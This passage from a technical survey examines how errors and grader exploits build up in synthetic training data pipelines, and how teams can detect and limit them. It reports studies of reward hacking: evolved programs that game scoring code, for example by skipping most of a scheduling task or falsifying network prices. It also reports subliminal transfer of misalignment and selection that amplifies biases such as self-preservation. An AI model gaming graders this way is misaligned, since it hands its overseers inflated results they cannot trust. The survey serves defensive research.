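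They give no error counts, so this is a practical observation rather than a measurement. The cause may be errors accumulating from parent to child, or instructions becoming too complex for the documents to support. Drift may not be inevitable, since Röpke and colleagues found no significant rise in invalid math problems over ten rewrites.

### A model of the build-up

Assume that each mutation breaks 10% of sound samples, that broken samples stay broken, and that the grader passes 95% of sound samples. The pipeline drops rejected samples and uses all the rest as parents.

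Suppose the grader passes 40% of broken samples, and the pipeline starts with 1,000 sound ones. The first mutation leaves 900 sound and 100 broken samples. The grader passes 855 of the sound ones and 40 of the broken ones, so 4.5% of the survivors are broken. This share levels off near 8%. It grows more slowly each round because the grader has more broken samples to remove.

If the grader can't detect the fault, it passes 95% of broken samples, the same rate as for good ones. Filtering then has no effect on the broken samples' share of the data, which reaches 34% after four rounds and keeps growing.

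In general, if mutation breaks a share b of sound samples and the grader passes a share a of sound samples and c of broken ones, the broken share levels off at

bc / ((1 − b)(a − c)).

This holds only if c is below a(1 − b), which is 85.5% in the example. Above that limit, the grader removes broken items too slowly to offset the ones mutations add, and the broken share approaches 100%.

Real pipelines produce faults of both kinds. Suppose each mutation introduces a fault the grader can detect into 8% of the samples without one, and a fault it can't detect into 2%. The last two columns of the table show the result.

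| Round | Broken, if the grader passes 40% of broken samples | Broken, if it passes 95% | Mixed case: detectable faults | Mixed case: undetectable faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 19.0% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.3% |

Mutation creates undetectable faults only a quarter as often as detectable ones. After ten rounds, however, the undetectable faults are nearly three times as common, because filtering removes the detectable ones and lets the others accumulate.

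The grader's pass rate can give the wrong impression of which dataset is better. If the grader catches 60% of broken samples, its overall pass rate falls from 89.5% in the first round to about 85.5%. If it can't detect the faults at all, the pass rate stays at 95% while the data gets steadily worse.

Rewriting can also repair a sample, for instance by dropping a contradictory clause. If each round repaired 10% of the broken samples, the share of samples with undetectable faults would level off at 50% instead of approaching 100%. At a 30% repair rate, it would level off at 25%. This leveling off could explain why Röpke and colleagues saw no rise.

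How much errors build up also depends on which samples are rewritten. Tag-Evol rewrites the original seeds every time, so each sample carries the errors of only one rewrite. A dataset that merges all rounds, as Evol-Instruct's does, has a lower error rate than its last round. If the seeds and four rounds contributed equally, the error rate in the table's worst case would average 18%.

### Audits of generated datasets

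Audits of finished datasets usually measure the share of broken samples, not how often each mutation breaks one. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 synthetic programming tasks. Its pipeline had already chosen a solution for each task and set the expected test outputs by vote. Even so, 10.0% of the tasks were not well defined, 12.7% had a wrong solution, and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs.

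One cause explained 94% of the wrong outputs. Some tasks asked for a function without specifying a standard input and output format, and their tests had empty expected outputs. Voting had missed these errors, and someone had to read the samples to find the pattern. The researchers then added a short, fixed rule that rejects it. If the audited tasks are typical, the rule should reduce the rate of wrong outputs to about 1%.

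*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports on 100 families of logic puzzles evolved by OpenAI's o4-mini. Each family includes a program that generates puzzles and several programs that check the answers. Of the 100 families, 78 were fully correct, seven had minor issues and 15 were unusable. In five of the unusable families, the checking programs disagreed, which the pipeline detects automatically. Two other unusable families lacked necessary information. Because one family can generate many puzzles, a single undetected fault can affect many samples.

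Faults can also come from the software around a grader. UltraFeedback is a widely used open dataset in which a language model scored responses from other models. A GitHub issue from November 2023, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), reported a bug that had turned some of the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones such as 10 or 8. Argilla, a data-labeling software company, had noticed the problem by sorting the preferred responses by score and reading those at the top. According to dvsrepo, early work on a model called Notus showed that avoiding the faulty score produced a better model.

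Selecting the top scorers concentrates the errors from a bug like this. If 3% of responses deserve a 10 and the bug gives a 10 to another 1% that deserve a 1, a quarter of the top-scoring responses are among the worst in the dataset.

*Helpful or Safe?* examines how preference labels in UltraFeedback can hide conflicts between values. The original dataset scores responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version keeps only which of two responses won. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the label has to favor one, and a developer can't tell from it which value decided the outcome.

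### Random noise and consistent error

A model can learn from data with many scattered errors, as the gains from Self-Instruct's flawed data showed. Consistent errors are more harmful. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 samples of ten equally common kinds of problem, and 100 of the answers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one in each kind, and the model can still learn the right methods. If all the errors fall in one kind, every answer of that kind is wrong, and the model learns the wrong method for it. A blind spot in the grader tends to produce the second pattern, though the error rate is 10% in both.

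Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied when filtering makes noisy synthetic data useful. They call whatever accepts or rejects samples a verifier. With random errors in labels that have two possible values, the verified data can train a good model if correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. For a verifier that accepts a share φ of correct labels and ψ of wrong ones, the generator's error rate must therefore be below

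φ / (φ + ψ).

The limit is 70% for a grader that passes 95% of correct samples and 40% of wrong ones, and 50% for a grader that can't tell the two apart.

The researchers also trained models on synthetic solutions to a numerical task. Without verification, a model trained on 10 million samples did worse than the generator, even though the generator's original training set was 50 times smaller. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With imperfect verifiers, the data helped only once the verifier reached a certain quality, which was close to the threshold the theory predicted.

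The formula does not cover consistent errors. A dataset can be well below the limit overall even when most answers are wrong for the one kind of problem the grader misjudges.

### When verification prevents model collapse

Model collapse usually refers to the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own output. Filtering that output with a verifier can prevent it, but the outcome depends on the verifier's own estimate of what is correct. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear regression, where a model estimates unknown coefficients from data, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier accepts points that roughly fit its own estimate of the coefficients, and the next model learns from the accepted points.

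Filtering reduces random error but adds the verifier's bias, so one round helps if the reduction is larger than the bias. Over many rounds, the model moves toward the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. Its distance from that estimate falls by at least a constant factor each round, apart from random noise, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

In an invented example, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 5. Each round halves the model's distance to 11, so its estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. The error falls from 5 to 0.25 in three rounds, then rises toward 1. A team that stopped checking after the third round would conclude that the loop was working. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but still to 11.

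Yi and colleagues also tested the process on a model that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, keeping only the 10% for each digit that a verifier scored as most realistic. On a measure where lower is better, the best result was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images got much worse. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse.

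In a third test, a small language model summarized news articles, and the program kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores improved for several rounds and then leveled off, while scores without filtering stayed about the same.

In both tests, the successful verifier had information that the generator lacked. The strongest digit verifier had seen all 60,000 real images, and the news verifier had the reference summaries. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that, in some settings, a verified subset of synthetic data can outperform a full human-written dataset. These results are less reassuring about pipelines in which one model generates and grades everything, because its verdicts add no outside knowledge.

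The theorem applies when each new model generates the next round's data. An evolutionary pipeline with a fixed generator does not meet this condition until its developers use the trained model as the next generator.

### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured label errors in a loop that retrains its models. The loop starts with two copies of a base model and no training problems. One copy, the Challenger, writes math problems. The other, the Solver, attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The pipeline trains the Solver only on problems for which three to seven attempts match the label. The Challenger earns the highest reward when half of the attempts match.

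For the 4-billion-parameter model, label accuracy was 79% in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third when the researchers checked 200 questions per round against GPT-4o's answers. Accuracy was lower against Gemini's answers. The table shows these figures alongside the average score on math benchmarks, which was 42.6 before training, and includes a version in which one model played both roles.

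| Round | Label accuracy, two models | Math score, two models | Label accuracy, one model | Math score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

By the third round, the accuracy estimates based on GPT-4o and Gemini were 14 points apart. The samples differed, and GPT-4o may have shared more of the Solver's mistakes, but accuracy clearly fell either way. The problems had also become harder. A fixed version of the Solver answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly and 47% of the third round's.

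A wrong label in this loop is the Solver's most common mistake on the problem, so training reinforces a consistent error. The version that used one model to both write and solve problems had less accurate labels in every round, and its math score declined from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a model becomes overconfident.

However, label errors do not fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its labels were only 48.8% accurate, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after a round with 70.6% label accuracy. The researchers suggest that a loss of diversity or the amplification of the model's own biases may also contribute.

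Labels can become more accurate in other self-training loops. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with some labeled problems and gradually adds unlabeled ones from an existing collection. Label accuracy rose steadily over three rounds, even as the problems got harder. R-Zero generates all its problems and keeps them at the limit of the Solver's ability. This may explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated it as the cause.

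### Traits carried by clean-looking data

Even a sample without errors can transmit an unwanted trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

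Another of their experiments is closer to a data pipeline. A teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code solved school-level math problems. They then removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, and trained the student on the rest. About 8% of the student's responses to neutral questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1% for control models. A grader that checked only the math would have approved this dataset.

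Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can therefore pick up traits unrelated to the text. The effect mostly disappears between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. A generator from a different model family should therefore protect well against this effect. The risk is greater when developers use one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base.

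*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that complex traits can also pass to the student. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions from Alpaca. Training on these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers trained only certain parts of both models. Answers from an untrained teacher had no such effect. In another experiment, the student learned a hidden rule from number sequences, replying in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. Some experiments worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which a dataset of plain text does not contain.

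The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of responses when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

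These findings limit the risk but do not rule it out, since LoRA is a common training method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new training tasks tested and presents a method for detecting and preventing it. Shuffling or regenerating the data may not prevent transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), artificial number sequences that preserved only some of the teacher's statistics still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in small models.

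None of these experiments included evolutionary selection. If the hidden signal has no effect on the grader score, selection should neither spread nor remove it.

### Biases that accompany better answers

Selection can spread an unwanted trait if the generator's better answers tend to have it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this hitchhiking, described earlier, with best-of-n in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" about as often as poor answers that did not. They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Without selection, 45.4% of answers mentioned "AI". The share rose to 81.6% with best-of-4 and 97.2% with best-of-16.

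When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. A judge that assessed only quality would have produced much the same result, because a random set of four answers includes at least one of the good ones about 91% of the time.

The reward model learned to favor the keyword, but replacing it did not solve the problem. In a related setup, the model linked quality and keyword only if the prompt contained "can you". Mentions of AI still increased with n when the answers were scored by any of four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. The same method amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and a drive for self-preservation.

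Selection can raise the share of biased answers even when bias is only weakly linked to quality. When biased answers were only slightly better than unbiased ones, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of candidates increased from one to 16. The share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

A more accurate grader could even spread the bias faster, because it would pick the good answers more reliably. A pipeline has to weaken the link between the trait and answer quality, for example by having the generator write equally good answers without the trait. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and it is still unknown how often ordinary training produces one.

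## What makes a grader harder to exploit?

A team can combine several graders, correct a known bias, rewrite the grader's prompt, add programmatic checks, or select less strictly. Each method stops some exploits but misses others.

### Panels of graders

Averaging several graders' scores helps to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. Suppose that k graders each have an error variance of s², and that any two graders' errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average score then has a variance of

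s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

With five graders and a pairwise error correlation of r = 0.6, the panel's error variance is 68% of one grader's (0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68). If the errors were independent, it would be only 20%. Adding more graders hardly helps, because the share cannot fall below r, which is 60% here.

In the earlier example with 100 candidates, a single grader picked a winner with an expected quality of 1.77 and overrated it by the same amount. This panel would reduce the overrating by 0.45, to 1.32, but raise the winner's expected quality by only 0.16, to 1.93.

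Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found a similar pattern when they tested every combination of five graders on school-level math problems, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single grader, and its scores overstated quality by much less. More complicated ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or weighting graders by their error correlations, did not pick clearly better answers than the average. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

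Measured correlations between language-model graders are below 0.6 but still high enough to limit what a panel adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent graders. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers.

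*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, ten open-weight graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate their shared errors.

These averages understate the problem of an exploit that fools the whole panel. In the earlier example, a rare feature added 10 points to a sample's score. If it fools all five graders, it still adds 10 points to the average. If it fools only one, it adds 2 points, and an ordinary candidate usually wins, since the best of 1,000 has a score of about 4.2.

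In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a single reward model with a panel helped, but helped less when the panel's members shared the same pretraining. They used reward models to choose among candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summaries were rated higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel of five whose members differed only in their final stage of training, and 90% with a panel whose members had also been pretrained separately.

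When Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators against such panels, however, the exploits that worked on every member survived. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the training data but in about half of the trained generator's answers. In another task, summaries doubled in length. They note that their results, which came mostly from human preference data, are less favorable than those of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used synthetic labels.

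Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every grader gives a bonus to answers with lists. The scores would be the same if lists made answers that much better, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the scores. Disagreement within a panel reveals only the errors that its members do not share.

### Majority or unanimity

Many pipelines need a yes-or-no decision instead of an average. The table uses a hypothetical case in which ordinary samples pass each of three graders 60% of the time, independently, and samples with an exploit always pass any grader the exploit fools. The last two columns show the survival rate of samples with the exploit divided by that of ordinary samples.

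| Pass rule | Ordinary samples that pass | Exploit fools one grader | Exploit fools every grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 60% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Two of three | 65% | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| All three | 22% | 1.67 | 4.63 |

A majority vote weakens both kinds of exploit. Requiring unanimity gives no protection against an exploit that fools one grader, and it makes a shared exploit spread much faster because so few ordinary samples pass. Real graders' verdicts are correlated, which would bring all three rows closer together, but requiring unanimity is still risky in a pipeline that generates new samples from those that pass.

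Requiring graders to be unanimous makes more sense when the main danger is wrong labels. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one follows from the other, and kept only those that their current classifier got wrong. This selects for difficult examples but also for mislabeled ones, because a classifier that answers correctly appears to fail if the label is wrong. They therefore also required three graders to all agree with the label. Training on the resulting data raised the classifier's accuracy on one benchmark from 88.48% to 92.60%. The method also learned which types of failure to train on, so the gain cannot be credited to unanimity alone.

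Several models can also help choose instructions instead of voting on answers. In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 100,000 instructions, answers to them from 19 models, and scores for those answers from three reward models. They favored instructions on which the average score was low, scores varied widely, or larger models scored higher. To preserve variety, they then took equal numbers from ten clusters of similar instructions.

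Training a small Llama model on the selected data raised its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench to 7.10 out of 10, compared with 6.36 for randomly chosen data. A small Qwen model scored 7.13, about the same as before training. A language model graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the reward models. Favoring low average scores could also select broken instructions, which no model can answer well. The comparison by model size may remove some of them, since a larger model should have little advantage on a question with no answer.

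### Correcting a known bias

A team that knows its grader favors long answers can subtract points for length, but selection may then shift to another feature that the grader overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and different length penalties. The table compares the runs without a penalty and those with the strongest one.

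| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that tested only those would have missed both changes. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which rules out reinforcement learning alone as the cause. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, and that reward models already score answers without them higher.

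A team cannot reliably detect this by checking the corrected grader on a fixed set of ordinary samples. In an invented example, a grader adds 2 points for length and 1 for confident wording, and the team removes the length bonus. Two generators each write a long and a short version of every answer.

- Generator A's versions are equally confident, and the long one is only padded. Before the correction, the long version wins by 3 points to 1. Afterward, the versions tie at 1 point each, so padding no longer helps.
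- Generator B's long version expresses doubt, while its short version is confident. Before the correction, the long version wins by 2 points to 1. Afterward, the short version wins by 1 to 0, so the selected answers become more confident.

The correction removed a bias for generator A, but for generator B it replaced a preference for length with a preference for confidence, which lowers accuracy if the doubts were justified. The team's test samples come from neither generator, so the test results are the same in both cases.

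The proof by Lamparth and colleagues uses the same idea. They keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test samples fixed, and vary only the generator. Every statistic computed from the test samples is the same for every generator, even if it uses each sample's true quality. But optimization has a different outcome for each of four generators: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a relocated bias, or a loss of quality from overcorrection. So no test on those samples can distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one.

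They also prove that a team can tell these outcomes apart by comparing what optimization produces with and without the correction. The team has to measure true quality and every other feature that selection might exploit. It can't list every such feature in advance, so a good result shows that the exploitation hasn't moved to the features it measured, but it could have moved to others.

Published corrections for length bias have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers in a test set. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. In one case, best-of-n solved 3.6 percentage points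 fewer math problems with the corrected scores than with the original ones.

Another correction still improved results for four of five reward models, so removing a bias can be worthwhile. But none of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out the possibility that the bias had moved elsewhere.

### Rewriting the grader's prompt

Clearer instructions, which seem the easiest remedy, did little in the one loop for which Wahi reports every round. The grader rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and the aim was to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. It was often too lenient. For instance, it rated a service 4 for robustness, while a human expert rated it 1 because it kept allocating memory without releasing it.

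| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify the rating | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

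Four rounds of changes to the rubric brought no gain in agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only required the grader to write its rationale before its score, which raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a grader that gives its score first then writes reasons to justify that score.

The improvement is five more directories than in round five and three more than in round one, and each result comes from a single run. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to those scores labeled the others. On the 15 directories used for tuning, the final prompt agreed with the labels 80% of the time. If that rate held in the full test, the prompt agreed on only about 41% of the rest. Changing the order of rationale and score is easy and worth testing, but these results do not show how much it helps in general.

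Better agreement also doesn't guarantee resistance to exploits, and Wahi did not measure that resistance in this experiment. A grader that reasons before grading may still favor text with the standard terms that another of Wahi's optimizers learned to insert.

Labeled examples may help more if they shape the whole grading procedure. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, treated the grader as a program and evolved its prompt, evidence extraction and score adjustments together. They did this on records of an agent shopping for clothes, where the true rewards were known. They then froze the grader and used it to guide 40 rounds of evolution on other products, without access to the true rewards.

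Starting from an unoptimized agent, the loop reached an average true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a grader with a fixed rubric, and the difference persisted on new tasks. In all five runs, the evolved grader selected the candidate program with the highest true reward, so there is no sign that the loop exploited it. However, the true scoring rule was the same for clothes as for other products, and teams that evolve instructions on many subjects cannot assume that one rule applies to all of them.

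### Checks by execution

Confident wording cannot influence a program that runs code and compares its output with the expected result. But someone has to supply the expected result, and tests written by a language model are often wrong. *EVOSYN* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by evolving a strategy for deciding which generated tests to trust.

For each coding problem, a model writes 16 solutions and 16 sets of tests, and a program runs every solution against every set. A filtering strategy uses the results to rank both the solutions and the tests. The initial strategy favored solutions that passed many tests and tests that many solutions passed. This strategy is flawed because a test that accepts every solution gets the highest rank.

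Over 20 rounds, a language model proposed better strategies, and Du and colleagues scored each on seed problems with human-written tests. A strategy earned credit for a problem only if it met two conditions:

1. Its top-ranked solution passed the human-written tests.
2. Its best and worst solutions each got the same result from its top-ranked generated test as from the human-written ones.

The best strategy scored each solution by the share of tests it passed, and each test by the average score of the solutions that passed it minus the average score of those that failed it. If the passing solutions average 0.8 and the failing ones 0.3, the test scores 0.5. A faulty test that mainly weak solutions pass gets a negative score.

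A final step discards problems whose tests produce no differences in ranking, usually because the problems are too easy or the tests are useless. Du and colleagues then trained models on the remaining data. As a control, they used the same problems but chose one of the generated test sets at random. The table gives accuracy in percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and on AgentBench-OS, which tests work in an operating system.

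| Benchmark and model | Before training | Random tests | Selected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| AgentBench-OS, Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| AgentBench-OS, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| AgentBench-OS, Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 32.8 | 44.9 |

The selected tests were better in all six comparisons. The same 129 AgentBench-OS tasks served as seeds for the synthetic data and as the final test, which may have raised the scores with both random and selected tests. The difference between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

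The method also takes a lot of compute, at 256 executions per problem, and discards most of the data. For LiveCodeBench, Du and colleagues tried it on 1,250 problems and ended with 231 usable ones. Even the best strategy's rankings conflicted with the human-written tests on many seed problems.

Problems with a definite answer can be tested with fewer resources and without executing anything. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has a model solve each synthetic problem several times and rejects the problem if the most common answer differs from the stored one. This catches many ambiguous questions and wrong answers. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, because the most common answer is then wrong.

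### Rules that overrule the grader

Simple rules can protect a loop even if they cannot measure quality. In Wahi's prompt-rewriting loops, a program limits how many edits and new examples each change may contain. It also looks for text that tells the model to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still has a valid structure and asks for the same output format. A language model then reviews the change, and the loop accepts it only if both the program and the reviewer approve.

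An exploit therefore has to get past both the rules and the model. If passing the rules were enough, it would only have to get past the rules. A data pipeline can apply the same approach by rejecting samples with missing fields, leftover fragments of the rewriting prompt or code that does not run, regardless of the grader's score.

Rules catch only the problems someone anticipated. Wahi's automatic checks stopped 13 changes, and six of those had already passed the rules and the model's review. The damage from these six showed up only when the loop reran the evaluation, and the loop then reversed them. One had reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the evaluation helps only if the evaluation is sound, because a change that exploits it raises the pass rate.

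For most open-ended instructions, execution and rules can check only part of what makes a sample good. A program can count the words in a cover letter, but it can't check whether the letter is persuasive, whether advice to a tenant is sensible, or whether a harder version of a question is worth asking. Judging these qualities still requires a language-model grader or people.

### Exploited program verifiers

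Selection can exploit graders that are ordinary programs as well as those that are language models. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model evolved programs for five optimization tasks. In one task, the evolved program had to schedule 300 database transactions for maximum throughput. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, but the scoring program accepted this incomplete schedule and gave it five times the score of the best program found without evolution.

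Breeding then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of candidates reached the exploit's score. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2%.

Another task was to plan cheap data transfers through a network. The scoring program calculated costs from the network data in the submitted plan instead of the original data, so a plan with false prices could appear cheap. Running the program again gave the same wrong cost, and the plan did deliver all the data, so the researchers found the exploit only by comparing the plan's network data with the original.

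Three of the five scoring programs accepted solutions that skipped most of the task. The scoring programs for the two mathematical tasks validated the solutions, and the researchers report no exploits there. A scoring program should therefore check that the whole task is done before measuring how well it was done, and take its facts from a source that the candidate can't edit.

### Selecting less strictly

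Weaker selection limits the damage from exploits that nobody has found yet. Suppose again that one sample in 1,000 has the feature that adds 10 points, and that quality and ordinary error have equal variance. The table shows what happens as a pipeline keeps a smaller share of its samples.

| Share of samples kept | Share of survivors with the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 0.56 |
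| Top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 1.19 |

Average quality is highest when only the top 1% is kept, but a tenth of those survivors have the exploit. Keeping the top 10% lowers average quality somewhat and reduces that share to 1%. The best cutoff depends on how common the exploit is and how much harm it does, which a team usually doesn't know.

A threshold also removes the advantage of scoring far above it, as long as the pipeline chooses at random among passing samples. In the earlier example, picking the highest scorer out of 1,000 gave an expected quality of 0.97. A random pick from the top 10% of the same candidates would give about 1.23, because the exploit would rarely be chosen. The threshold in *FineInstructions* works similarly. However, a threshold does not fix a grader's blind spot, and some ill-formed pairs passed even the perfect-score rule in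 *DKL*.

Running fewer generations gives an inherited exploit less time to spread. A team can stop when quality stops improving, or regularly return to the original seeds, as DéjàQ does for part of its archive. Feedback from the grader increases the optimization pressure within a single generation. Wahi's loops let the optimizer use the reviewer's objections to revise a rejected change up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a change that succeeds on the third attempt may be better or may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

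Switching graders between generations slows the spread of exploits that work on only one of them. Suppose a pipeline rotates among three graders, and an exploit triples its carriers' survival rate under the first but has no effect under the other two. Over six generations, the exploit gets this advantage twice, so its share rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. With the first grader alone, its share would reach 42%. Rotation does not slow an exploit that works on all three.

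Retraining a grader on newly discovered exploits can also help, but it needs labels from outside the loop. When a search reacts to earlier scores, Afrin and Shihab's mathematical limit on overrating holds only if the graders stay calibrated on the new candidates, so a team has to keep checking the grader against fresh samples from the loop. Even repeated retraining may not be enough, since Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier was still easy to fool after 15 rounds.

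A pipeline can also draw independent samples instead of breeding new candidates from earlier ones. Oved and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contained earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling therefore got about six times as many attempts. After the researchers removed the exploits, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on a geometry problem in which small improvements kept adding up, it was 23% to 28% higher.

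Evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly leveled off, so the gap might grow with more compute. The tasks also rewarded a single best program, whereas a training set needs many good and varied samples. Independent sampling prevents an exploit from multiplying through descendants. But drawing six times as many candidates and keeping only the highest scorer makes a pipeline more likely to find a rare exploit, so it should instead choose at random among the samples that pass a threshold.

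## How can a team tell whether its pipeline is exploiting the grader?

A team can detect exploitation by having experts or programs judge samples from every generation and checking whether sample quality rises with the grader's scores. The team needs to measure accuracy and diversity separately, because a dataset can do well on either one and badly on the other.

### Quality by generation and score

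In each generation, the team saves every candidate, including the rejected ones, along with its grader score and its parent. It sorts the candidates into bands by score, draws some at random from each band, and has experts label them good or bad. For code and math, a program can do some of the labeling. The labelers should not see the score or the generation, since either could influence their labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a guide to auditing labels assigned by AI, likewise recommends hiding the outcome under study from the people who check the labels.

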